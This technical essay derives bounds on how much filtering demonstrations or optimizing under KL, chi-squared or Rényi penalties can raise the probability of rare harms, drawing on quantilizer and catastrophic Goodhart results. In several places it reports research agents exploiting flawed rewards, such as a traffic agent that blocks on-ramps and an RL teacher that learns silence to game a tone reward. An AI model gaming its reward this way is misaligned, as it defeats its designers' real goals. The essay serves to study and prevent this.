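**The KL divergence.** Here the argument uses the data-processing inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës prove for the whole Rényi family: merging outcomes can never increase the divergence between two distributions. Merge all behaviours into two outcomes, harmful and harmless, and write P for π(H). Then

P · log(P/ε) + (1 − P) · log((1 − P)/(1 − ε)) ≤ KL(π‖p)

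Solving this numerically for 2.30 nats gives a P of at most 20 per cent. A cruder version needs no solver:

P ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/ε)

This gives 22 per cent. The bound is so weak because the base rate enters only through its logarithm. Even for a harm with a base rate of one in a trillion, the exact KL bound is 9.5 per cent.

None of the three bounds can be improved without further information. The KL bound, for example, has to allow for a policy that causes the harm 20 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves exactly as the demonstrators do when they cause no harm. This policy has a KL divergence from p of 2.30 nats, the same as the top-10% filter, although it makes the harm about 200,000 times likelier.

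Chi-squared is more sensitive to large ratios than KL is. The average density ratio under π is 1 + χ², which *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) calls a coverage coefficient. If 1 per cent of a policy's behaviour has a density ratio of 100,000, it adds 1,000 to the average ratio but only 0.12 nats to the KL divergence. The paper argues that a KL penalty is therefore not enough to stop a language model from exploiting errors in its reward.

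The linear weights that are optimal under a chi-squared penalty also limit the largest ratio. If scores have a range of R and the penalty has strength β, the ratio is at most 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) for exponential weights. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) points out this contrast for language models. With R/β = 10, the limits are 11 and about 22,000, so the probability of a one-in-a-million harm could reach 0.0011 per cent with linear weights and 2.2 per cent with exponential weights.

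### The family that joins them

The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α(π‖p) = log( E_p[w^α] ) / (α − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals log(1 + χ²), which places chi-squared between KL (order 1) and log M (infinite order). Bounding a higher-order divergence limits the probability of rare behaviours more tightly.

Merging behaviours into harmful and harmless ones again gives a bound. The harmful part alone contributes P^α · ε^(1−α) to E_p[w^α], so dropping the harmless part and rearranging leaves

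π(H) ≤ ( ε · exp(D_α) )^((α−1)/α)

*Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) applies this inequality to a different kind of bad outcome. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change a program's output, and the inequality bounds how much likelier an unwelcome output becomes if that person hands over their data.

The top-10% filter has a divergence of 2.30 nats at every order, so it shows how much the order alone matters:

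| Order known | Bound on a one-in-a-million harm |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 20% |
| 1.5 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.32% |
| 4 | 0.018% |
| 10 | 0.0032% |
| Infinite | 0.001% |

(The figure for order 1 comes from the KL inequality, because the exponent in the general formula shrinks to zero there and the bound becomes 1. The figure for order 2 is slightly above the chi-squared bound because the formula drops the harmless part.)

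At every finite order, the multiplier grows as the harm gets rarer. In Mironov's example, the divergence of order 10 is 0.1. A probability of 50 per cent can rise to at most 58.6 per cent, and a probability of one in a million to at most 4.36 in a million. If 0.1 were the logarithm of the largest ratio, neither probability could rise by more than about 10.5 per cent of its original value. Mironov calls the finite-order guarantee more onerous to apply, because one must estimate the baseline risk before calculating the multiplier.

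Part of that factor of 4.36 comes from the formula rather than the divergence. Mironov notes that the bound isn't tight when the divergence is close to zero. Even if π and p were identical, the order-10 formula would allow the outcome to become four times as likely. The remedy is to calculate the bound at several orders and use the lowest result. In Mironov's tests, choosing from a fixed list of 13 orders gave almost the same bounds as searching over all orders.

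### The worst case under each rule

A designer who knows the filtering rule can calculate a tighter limit than any of these bounds. In all three rules compared earlier, the density ratio never falls as the score rises, so the probability of harm grows most when the harmful behaviours are the top-scoring millionth of what demonstrators do. The next table compares the probability of that millionth after filtering with the bounds, for each rule at a KL divergence of about 2.30 nats.

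| Rule | Bound from KL | Bound from χ² | Bound from largest ratio | Actual worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 10% | 20% | 0.30% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Best of 26 | 20% | 0.35% | 0.0026% | 0.0026% |
| Exponential weighting of normal scores | 20% | 1.0% | none | 0.46% |

For best-of-26, Mroueh's formula gives a chi-squared divergence of 12.3. The harm occurs whenever at least one of the 26 candidates is harmful, which has a probability of 2.6 in 100,000. Exponential weighting moves the bell curve of scores up by 2.15 standard deviations. The top millionth of the original scores starts 4.75 standard deviations above the old mean but only 2.61 above the new one, and 0.46 per cent of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. Exponential weighting therefore makes the harm about 4,600 times more likely, compared with 10 times under the top-10% filter.

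All three worst cases are far below the KL bound because none of the rules concentrates its divergence on a single rare event. Vyas and colleagues' second lemma builds on this observation. If the logarithm of the density ratio is rarely far from its average, which is the KL divergence, then KL gives a multiplier on ε much as the largest ratio does, and the bound adds an allowance for the cases where the ratio is unusually high. Under a top-q filter the logarithm never varies, so the allowance is zero. Under exponential weighting of normal scores, the logarithm has a standard deviation of 2.15 nats. The ratio exceeds 4,000 in 0.26 per cent of cases, so a one-sided version of Vyas and colleagues' argument limits the probability of harm to 4,000 × ε plus 0.26 per cent, or about 0.66 per cent.

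The Rényi bound does nearly as well. Mironov shows that when a normal distribution shifts without changing its spread, the divergence of order α is α times the KL divergence. Choosing the best order then gives

π(H) ≤ exp( −(√log(1/ε) − √KL)² )

as long as KL is below log(1/ε). At 2.30 nats the best order is about 2.4 and the bound is 0.79 per cent.

These figures assume that scores are normally distributed. Suppose that every demonstration has the same score except for the one in a million that is harmful, which a scoring error puts 12.4β higher. Exponential weighting then has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats and produces the harm 20 per cent of the time, the highest probability the KL bound allows at that divergence. At β = 0.05, the temperature in the advantage-weighted regression experiments, a scoring error of 0.62 would be enough to produce this result if the weights had no cap.

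When selection is very gentle, the chi-squared bound can be misleading. Exponential weighting of normal scores with β = 10σ, where σ is their standard deviation, has a KL divergence of only 0.005 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 0.01. The chi-squared bound still allows a one-in-a-million harm to become 101 times likelier, but the formula above limits the increase to a factor of 1.7. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018) met the same problem in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, which studies how much a small change in a model's parameters affects the probability of a rare event. They call the variance-based bound "rather useless" because its limit on the relative change grows as 1/√ε, where ε is the event's probability.

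Under exponential weighting, the logarithm of the harm's probability initially rises at a rate per unit of 1/β equal to the average score of harmful demonstrations minus the overall average. Conditioning on an event of probability ε produces a KL divergence of log(1/ε) nats, so the ceiling σ · √(2KL) derived earlier limits that difference to σ · √(2 log(1/ε)). For a one-in-a-million harm, the ceiling is 5.3σ, while the true maximum for normal scores is 4.9σ. The variance-based bound would be 1,000σ.

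### Optimizers that aim for the rare event

A reinforcement learner with a KL limit can concentrate its divergence on particular outcomes, so it can come much closer to the KL bound than a fixed filter usually does. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that a limit on KL from a trusted policy ensures that very bad, unlikely outcomes "remain very unlikely", but how unlikely depends on the size of the limit. Making an event with base rate ε certain takes log(1/ε) nats, which is 13.8 for a one-in-a-million event. A limit of 2.30 nats lets a one-in-a-million event reach a probability of 20 per cent, and a limit of 10 nats lets it reach 76 per cent. With 20 nats, any event with a base rate above about 2 in a billion could become certain.

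Their experiment limited the KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. The language model Mixtral played a student, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher, earning reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Under the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because once both sides had been silent for a while, the original model also predicted silence.

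This kind of shift is easy to miss in the average KL divergence per token (a word or part of a word). When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer but kept the limit on total KL divergence the same, the average per token fell. Yet the silence was about as frequent as in the shorter conversations when the limit was 10 nats, and more frequent when it was 20. They advise people who fine-tune language models to think about the total KL divergence.

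An event that is impossible under p stays impossible under any policy with a finite KL divergence from p.

A limit on total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event, lacks even that guarantee. A limit of 0.1 allows an event's probability to rise from zero to 10 per cent. Cohen and colleagues prove that an optimizer under such a limit makes only the actions with the highest expected score more likely, however rare they were. This is a problem if those actions exploit a flaw in the score. For the top-10% filter, the total variation distance is 0.9, so the bound allows the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to rise to 90 per cent.

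### Common harms and repeated use

The gap between the three bounds narrows as the harm becomes more common. The next table again takes a largest ratio of 10, a chi-squared divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of 2.30 nats:

| Base rate of harm (ε) | Bound from largest ratio | Bound from χ² | Bound from KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.30% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.6% | 43% |
| 5% | 50% | 70% | 89% |

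Even the strongest bound is weak for the 5 per cent harm, and slightly stronger selection makes it useless. Suppose 5 per cent of demonstrators skip a safety check, skipping it saves time, and the score is speed. Keeping only the fastest 5 per cent gives a KL divergence of only 4.3 bits and makes no behaviour more than 20 times as likely. The bound on skipping the check is then 20 × 5 per cent, or 100 per cent, and everyone in the fastest 5 per cent may have skipped it.

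This matters even if the two groups overlap only partly. Suppose completion times are normally distributed with the same spread among people who do the check and people who skip it, and that skipping saves two standard deviations on average. People who skipped then make up 52 per cent of the fastest 5 per cent. If skipping saves four standard deviations, they make up 92 per cent.

The bound for a top-q filter is empty once ε reaches q, because M · ε is then at least 1. Using KL or chi-squared divergence instead doesn't change this threshold. The KL bound becomes empty when the divergence reaches log(1/ε), and the chi-squared bound when it reaches 1/ε − 1. For a top-q filter, both happen at ε = q.

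The copyright literature has the same gap. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains a protected text and asks the model to print it. The safe model would print it too, so limiting the ratio between the two models' probabilities does not prevent the copying. They consider this reasonable, since the user supplied the text. Aloni Cohen is more critical. His *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) shows that a model can meet their definition and still reproduce a training text word for word when the prompt contains only the text's unprotected ideas. Limiting the ratio prevents copying only if the safe model's own probability of copying is negligible.

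Cohen also shows that the guarantee covers one prompt at a time. A user who sends a fixed series of prompts can extract a few bits of a protected text with each one and eventually recover all of it. Repeated use is the simplest version of this problem for a demonstration filter. A harm with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per episode has a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once in 100,000 independent episodes. At the demonstrators' rate of one in a million, the chance is 9.5 per cent.

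Filtering single decisions is riskier than filtering whole episodes, because the probability ratios multiply across decisions. Suppose an accident requires three unusual actions in a row, and demonstrators take each one with probability 1 in 100 after taking the previous ones. The accident then happens once in a million episodes. Keeping the top tenth of episodes can raise that to at most 1 in 100,000. Keeping the top tenth of actions at each step can raise the probability of each action to 1 in 10, and the probability of the accident to 1 in 1,000.

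## What if a single harm can be arbitrarily large?

Limiting the probability of a harm is enough only if we know how bad the harm can get. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a scratched table is trivial, but the same chance of a billion-dollar loss costs $10,000 per attempt on average. When losses vary in size, we need to limit the expected loss, the average loss over everything the learner might do.

Let L be the part of the loss that is missing from the score. MIRI's example is an agent told to win money on the stock market that has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose L is never negative and averages k under the demonstrators. If M is the largest density ratio, then

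E_π[L] = E_p[w · L] ≤ M · k

For a top-q filter, M is 1/q, so the hidden loss averages at most k/q. If demonstrators cause an average of $2 of unscored damage per episode, a learner that copies the top 10 per cent causes at most $20 per episode on average. The bound is the same whether the demonstrators cause $2 of damage every time or $2 million once in a million episodes.

### How hard to filter

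If true performance is the score minus the hidden loss, average performance under a top-q filter is at least E_π[r] − k/q. Stronger filtering raises both the average score, E_π[r], and the bound on the average hidden loss, k/q. The next table assumes that scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and that k = 0.1σ. All figures are in units of σ, with the demonstrators' average score set to zero.

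| Fraction kept | Gain in score | Maximum expected hidden loss | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 2.00 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 10.00 | −7.33 |

The guarantee is best when q, the fraction of demonstrations the filter keeps, is about one fifth. As q falls below that, the score rises slowly, while the upper bound on the hidden loss doubles each time q halves.

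The designer has to assume a value for k, because the score doesn't measure the hidden loss. Carey justifies the assumption by arguing that a teacher may leave things out of the explicit instructions but must then demonstrate them properly.

### When the guarantee is the best possible

No rule with a higher average score than the top-q filter offers as good a guarantee against hidden losses. Taylor proved this in the original quantilizer paper, and Carey gives a version of the proof. If a rule has a largest density ratio of M and all the hidden loss falls on the behaviour with that ratio, the expected loss is exactly M · k, so the rule cannot guarantee a smaller one. Among all rules with that largest ratio, the top-q filter with q = 1/M has the highest average score, as shown earlier.

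If a learner ever does something the demonstrators never do, there is no guaranteed limit on its harm, because the loss from that action could be any size without changing k. Carey points out that this rules out many methods that maximize a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations. If actions vary continuously, such a method can settle on a single action, which has zero probability under p.

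The k/q guarantee assumes that the score leaves out only losses. Suppose it also leaves out benefits, worth at most c per behaviour, and that the hidden value averages at least −k under the demonstrators. The shortfall from c is then never negative and averages at most c + k, so after filtering it averages at most (c + k)/q. The guarantee becomes

average hidden value ≥ −k/q − c · (1 − q)/q

With k = 0, c = 1 and q = 0.1, the average hidden value could fall from 0 to −9, and the guarantee disappears as c grows.

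In the running example, where the filter keeps C and D, suppose each D has a hidden value of −10x and each A has one of 2.5x. Demonstrators do D 10 per cent of the time and A 40 per cent of the time, so the hidden values cancel out. The filter removes A and raises D's probability to a third, so the average hidden value falls to −3.3x, where x can be any size. Moving even 0.1 percentage points of probability from A to D would lower the average by 0.0125x. Carey proves more generally that if hidden value has no limit in either direction, only unfiltered imitation keeps any guarantee. A limit on the density ratio doesn't prevent this, because a top-q filter can still remove a good behaviour entirely.

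Carey also considers hidden value that can be arbitrarily good but never worse than −c. The best guarantee then comes from either always taking the highest-scoring action, which loses at most c, or copying the demonstrators without filtering. Filtering cannot improve on the better of the two.

Whether k/q is a reasonable guarantee depends on the task. It is reasonable for a robot that sorts parcels, because the robot has little chance of doing enormous unmeasured good. The guarantee is harder to defend for an agent that gives medical advice, because the slow, low-scoring demonstrations may include those in which the demonstrator detected a serious illness.

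### Why a KL limit doesn't bound the expected loss

Suppose the probability that a loss exceeds t is 1/t², for every t above 1. The average loss is 2. One loss in a trillion exceeds a million, and those losses average 2 million.

Now raise the probability of a loss above a million from one in a trillion to 1 in 10,000, and scale everything else down slightly. The KL divergence is

10⁻⁴ × log(10⁸) − 10⁻⁴ ≈ 0.0017 nats

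and the average loss rises by 10⁻⁴ × 2 million, or 200. Going further into the tail is even worse. Raising the probability of a loss above a billion to one in a million adds 2,000 to the average loss, at a KL divergence of only 0.00003 nats. No KL limit above zero, however small, keeps the average loss finite.

If the density ratio is at most 10, the average loss is at most 20. Even this bound is loose for this distribution. A top-10% filter that kept exactly the most damaging behaviours would have an average loss of 6.3, and best-of-26 would have an average loss of 9.1 if it always picked the most damaging candidate.

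Exponential weighting is riskier. If the score equalled the logarithm of the loss, at β = 1 each behaviour's weight would equal its loss. The KL divergence would be only 0.31 nats, but the average loss would be infinite. In a finite dataset the average is finite, but the few largest losses would dominate it.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). If U is heavy-tailed under the original policy, then for any target value of U and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

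To construct such a policy, choose a threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the average reward. If F(t) was the original probability of exceeding t, the KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/F(t))

If the tail is exponential, with F(t) = e^(−t), then −ln F(t) = t and the limit stays at c nats however high the threshold t is. If the tail is heavy, −ln F(t) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

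A policy this close to the original behaves almost identically nearly all the time, so if the true value V is light-tailed, its average can hardly change and almost all of the extra reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although in their result the policy is about as good as the original while its proxy reward is enormous. The true value can fall without limit at a tiny KL divergence only if the hidden losses are heavy-tailed, as in the 1/t² example. This can happen even if the score is bounded.

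The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed KL penalty, reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow without limit, which might still produce real gains. They think catastrophic Goodhart is likely when training caps the KL divergence or adjusts the penalty to hit a target.

The designer of a demonstration dataset can make a similar change on a small scale by duplicating the best recordings. If one recording out of 10,000 appears 100 times instead of once, the KL divergence is 0.036 nats, but that recording becomes 99 times as likely.

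### Strict filters and heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues also study what happens when a designer keeps only the behaviours whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold and then raises the threshold. This is a top-q filter with q approaching zero. They prove that the average true value of what remains returns to the original average if three conditions hold:

- the error is independent of the true value
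- the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed
- the true value has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error

When the error is heavy-tailed, an extreme score almost always comes from one huge error rather than from a fairly large error and a fairly high true value together. So the true value of a behaviour with an extreme score is like that of a behaviour drawn at random.

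Suppose the true value of demonstrations is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a random 1 per cent of them have a scoring error between 100 and 10,000.

| Fraction kept | Share with a scoring error | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.62 |
| 5% | 20% | 1.72 |
| 2% | 50% | 1.33 |
| 1% | 100% | 0 |

At 10 per cent, the errors hardly matter, because even a filter on the true value would reach only 1.75. At 1 per cent, the errors cancel the whole gain. The largest density ratio is 100, so the k/q guarantee still holds, but it limits harm without ensuring any benefit.

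Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true value instead grows without limit as the threshold rises if the true value has no upper limit, the error is independent of the true value, and the error's tail is lighter than any exponential.

A counterexample in the paper shows that this second result depends heavily on the error being independent of true value. True value is again normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a larger standard deviation for behaviours with true values between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. Yet nearly all the highest scores come from mediocre behaviours with lucky errors, so the true value stops improving as the filter gets stricter. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the filter still favours the top of the range.) If the noisy behaviours were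 instead those with true values between −3 and −1, the limit would be −1, and a strict filter would do worse than no filter.

### How heavy are the tails in practice?

Kwa and colleagues tested a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores were roughly normally distributed, as were Starling's scores for the chat model's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

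Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, only modestly above the average, and the chat model would produce it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that used this sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. A top-q filter with the same divergence would keep only one sample in 630,000.

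These results suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and results from two small language reward models are weak evidence about scores for other tasks. Kwa and colleagues think that errors in real reward models probably depend on the true value, which would explain why people see overoptimization even with light tails.

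Capping the reward prevents a single huge error from dominating, but it can also misrepresent outcomes that really are extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with capped rewards has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Work on KL penalties often still assumes light tails. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for a misspecified reward with light-tailed noise and lists heavy-tailed errors as an open problem.

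### Limits that do control the average

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL limit with a limit on a Rényi divergence of order above 1. It considers rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to a scale factor, which allows heavy tails when θ is below 1. With heavy tails, a fixed Rényi limit keeps the average reward finite, but a fixed KL limit doesn't. The same argument shows that the average reward under best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), which is (log n)^2 when θ = 1/2. In the paper's language-model experiments, higher-order penalties inflated the tail of the reward less than a KL penalty did, and kept the proxy reward closer to the true reward.

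The 1/t² tail is too heavy for that theorem, but by Hölder's inequality, a limit on the Rényi divergence of any order above 2 still bounds the average loss. With a limit of 2.30 nats at order 3, the average loss is at most 11.7.

Order 2, which corresponds to the chi-squared divergence, is the borderline case. The loss has infinite variance, so a chi-squared limit gives no finite bound on the average loss, but the average grows very slowly as the largest possible loss increases. If no loss can exceed a trillion, a chi-squared limit of 9 lets the average rise by at most 22. The shift that added 200 to the average has a chi-squared divergence of about 10,000, so the limit of 9 would rule it out.

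### Guaranteeing a gain from correlation

These limits prevent disaster, but a designer also wants to know that filtering helps. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives such a guarantee from the correlation between the score and the true value under the original policy. In its traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated in ordinary driving. But an agent trained to maximize average speed blocks the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

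To derive the guarantee, measure the score and the true value in standard deviations from their averages under p. Call these y and v, and let ρ be their correlation. Then

v = ρ · y + √(1 − ρ²) · e

where e is the part of the true value that the score misses. It has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is uncorrelated with y.

Suppose filtering raises the average of y by g. As with the probability of harm earlier, the changes in the averages of y and e equal their covariances with the density ratio w. Since y and e are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the squares of these two covariances cannot add up to more than the variance of w, which is χ². The average of e can therefore fall by at most √(χ² − g²), and

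gain in true value ≥ ρ · g − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²)

Liu and colleagues derived this form in 2026. The original bound from Laidlaw and colleagues is slightly weaker but becomes positive at the same point, when

ρ > √(1 − g²/χ²)

For a top-10% filter on normal scores, g is 1.755 and χ² is 9, so the correlation between score and true value must exceed 0.81 to guarantee a gain. At a correlation of 0.9, the filter raises the average true value by at least 0.52 standard deviations. At 0.5, the average could fall by as much as 1.23 standard deviations. If the score and true value are jointly normal, the filter instead produces gains of 1.58 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.88 at 0.5. In the worst case, true value rises with the score over most of the range but drops among the top tenth of demonstrations, which the filter keeps.

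The required correlation varies widely between rules:

| Rule, with normal scores | KL in nats | χ² | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 0.42 |
| Keep the top 50% | 0.69 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Keep the top 10% | 2.30 | 9 | 0.81 |
| Best of 26 | 2.30 | 12.3 | 0.82 |
| Exponential, β = 0.47σ | 2.30 | 99 | 0.98 |
| Keep the top 1% | 4.61 | 99 | 0.96 |

The ratio g/√χ² is the correlation between the score and the density ratio, so the guarantee is strongest when the density ratio increases linearly with the score. Weighting demonstrations in proportion to a non-negative reward does this, as does keeping only the successes under a pass/fail score. The average true value then rises by ρ · √χ² standard deviations, so it rises whenever the true value is positively correlated with the score.

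The correlation has to hold among the behaviours the learner can choose between. If it arises because easy tasks have both higher scores and higher true values, it can't be used to tell which behaviour is better within a task. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation below 1, there are problems where a better policy exists but the bound can never rise above zero. In their examples, the learner cannot change how often each situation occurs.

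The correlation is also undefined if losses have infinite variance, as in the 1/t² example. Even with finite variance, a sample can be misleading. Suppose a few thousand recordings show a correlation of 0.9, but a one-in-a-million accident, unrelated to the score, causes a loss of 5,000 times the standard deviation of true value in those recordings. Including the accident raises the standard deviation about fivefold and lowers the correlation to 0.18, but the recordings would almost certainly contain no such accident.

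### Testing the chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on flawed rewards in five environments, with a penalty for moving away from a base policy. They compared KL and chi-squared penalties, applied either to the agent's choice of action in each state or to how often it visited each state (or each state-action pair). The table gives the median true reward over five runs. The last two columns are for the visit-based penalties and show the better result of the state and state-action versions.

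| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visits | χ² on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −10.2 | −10.7 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

In the fifth environment, a chatbot, the two ways of applying the penalty are equivalent. The base policy's true reward was 16.4. True reward fell to 9.2 without a penalty, but rose to 16.8 with a KL penalty and 16.9 with a chi-squared penalty.

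For pandemic control and insulin dosing, most of the improvement came from penalizing visits instead of actions, and chi-squared made less difference. Small changes in each insulin dose can add up to dangerous glucose levels while barely increasing a penalty on single actions. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that none of a broad class of penalties on action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared, can guarantee an improvement. The experimental results somewhat overstate how well every penalty works, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's strength using the true reward, which a designer normally cannot see.

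Liu and colleagues instead trained agents against the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation. In the same five environments, these agents had better worst-case rewards than agents trained with the earlier method and remained competitive on the actual true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values for the assumed correlation and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the value.

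Both methods estimate the density ratio with a neural network. Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained this network too little, so its agents still visited states that the base policy never reached, and no guarantee applies in those states. Training the network longer reduced these visits considerably.

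## Do the numbers still hold for the policy trained on the filtered data?

The density ratios and divergences calculated so far describe the filtered data. A policy trained on that data encounters tasks in different proportions and new random outcomes, and it must extrapolate where the data are sparse. The probability of a harm can therefore be far above the bound the filter implies.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

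In the earlier mixture of an easy task (90 per cent success) and a hard one (1 per cent), keeping the successes gave a KL divergence of 0.79 nats for the pooled data but an average of 2.36 nats per task. The pooled figure splits into two parts:

KL(pooled) = KL(task shares) + Σ π(task) · KL(within task)

About four fifths of the 0.79 nats comes from the first part, because filtering raises the easy task's share of the data from 50 to 99 per cent. That shift disappears in deployment if users still ask for both tasks equally often. The hard task's 4.61 nats has a weight of only 1.1 per cent in the second part. With equal demand, that weight returns to 50 per cent, so the policy moves 2.36 nats on average. When tasks keep their original proportions, the pooled figure cannot exceed this average, because log(1/s) is a convex function of the success rate s.

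The bounds on harm fail in the same way. Suppose 1 in 1,000 attempts at the hard task succeeds through a harmful shortcut, so the shortcut's base rate across both tasks is 1 in 2,000. A tenth of the hard task's successes use the shortcut, so a policy that copies them uses it in 10 per cent of hard tasks and 5 per cent of all tasks. That is 45 times the apparent limit of 0.11 per cent, which is the base rate multiplied by 2.2, the largest density ratio in the pooled data.

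A network may not get that far, since the hard task supplies only about 1 per cent of its training data. How fast it moves depends on how the designer balances the tasks. At the start of training on the pooled successes, a one-point gain in success rate gets the same weight on either task. If the designer includes equal numbers of successes from each task, the weight becomes 1/s, where s is the task's success rate. *SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo and colleagues, 2026) lists this as the weighting for training on successes. A one-point gain on the hard task then gets 90 times as much weight as one on the easy task. Balancing the data doesn't change the distribution that a perfect learner would copy on each task, but it gets an imperfect learner there sooner on the tasks with the largest density ratios.

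Hernandez and colleagues study a reinforcement learning method that weights a group of attempts at the same task by exp(r/β). With groups of eight and β close to zero, the hard task's weight is only 6.8 instead of 100, because most groups contain no success. No task's weight can exceed 7, however rare its successes.

Ranking all the demonstrations in one list can remove a task. If two tasks have equal numbers of demonstrations and every score on the first beats every score on the second, the top 10 per cent of the pooled data is the top 20 per cent of the first task. The second task has no data left, so the policy's behaviour on it depends entirely on how the network extrapolates. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* rules this out in its analysis of percentile cloning by assuming that, from every state, demonstrators clear the threshold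 with at least some minimum probability α. Filtering can then multiply the probability of any action in any state by at most 1/α, which can be much higher than 1/q.

### Luck in the middle of an episode

Suppose a robot can pick up a glass with grip A or grip B, and demonstrators use each half the time. Grip B always fails. Grip A works unless the glass slips, which happens 1 per cent of the time. When it slips, demonstrators let it fall 99 per cent of the time and otherwise make a violent grab, which always saves the glass.

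The overall success rate is 0.5 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01), or 49.5 per cent. Therefore, no episode is more than 2.02 times as likely in the filtered data, which keeps only the successes, as it was before filtering.

The same paper gives a formula for what a policy learns from filtered episodes. In a state s, it takes action a with probability

π(a|s) = p(a|s) · P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

After a slip, demonstrators succeed 1 per cent of the time, always by grabbing. Filtering therefore multiplies the probability of a grab after a slip by 100, and the trained policy grabs every time the glass slips. The policy also chooses grip A every time, and the glass still slips in 1 per cent of attempts.

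| | Filtered data | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of grip A, slip, grab | 0.01% | 1% |
| Density ratio of that sequence | 2.02 | 200 |
| KL in nats | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1.02 | 2.98 |

The KL divergence barely registers the change. If demonstrators grabbed only once in a million slips, the largest ratio in the data would still be 2.02, but the policy would make the sequence two million times likelier. (Its probability would stay at 1 per cent, because the policy can't grab more often than the glass slips.)

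The filtered data give no warning because they misrepresent how often the glass slips. Most slips end in failure, so among successful episodes only one in about 9,900 includes a slip. The density ratio of an episode is the product of two factors:

w = (ratios of the actions) × (ratios of the environment's responses)

For the sequence with the grab, the first factor is 2 × 100 = 200 and the second is 0.0101, so their product is 2.02. Cloning copies the actions but doesn't influence the environment, so the trained policy keeps only the first factor.

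*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example where the filtered data contain no bad outcomes. An agent can take a certain reward of 1 or choose between two gambles, and the recorded behaviour picks each of the three options equally often. One gamble pays 1 half the time, but its average reward is −2.5. Among the episodes that returned exactly 1, two thirds took the certain reward and one third won this gamble. A policy cloned from these episodes takes the gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, although every episode it learned from earned 1.

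Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained in this way reliably achieves the outcome it was selected for only if the selection leaves the environment's response probabilities unchanged, which means the second factor must equal 1. Their method, ESPER, is designed to meet this condition by sorting episodes into groups so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help predict the environment's next response. It then scores each episode by its group's average return instead of its own. The table compares ESPER with a policy conditioned on the return of single episodes. The highest possible average is 1.

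| Task | Conditioned on single returns | ESPER |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 |
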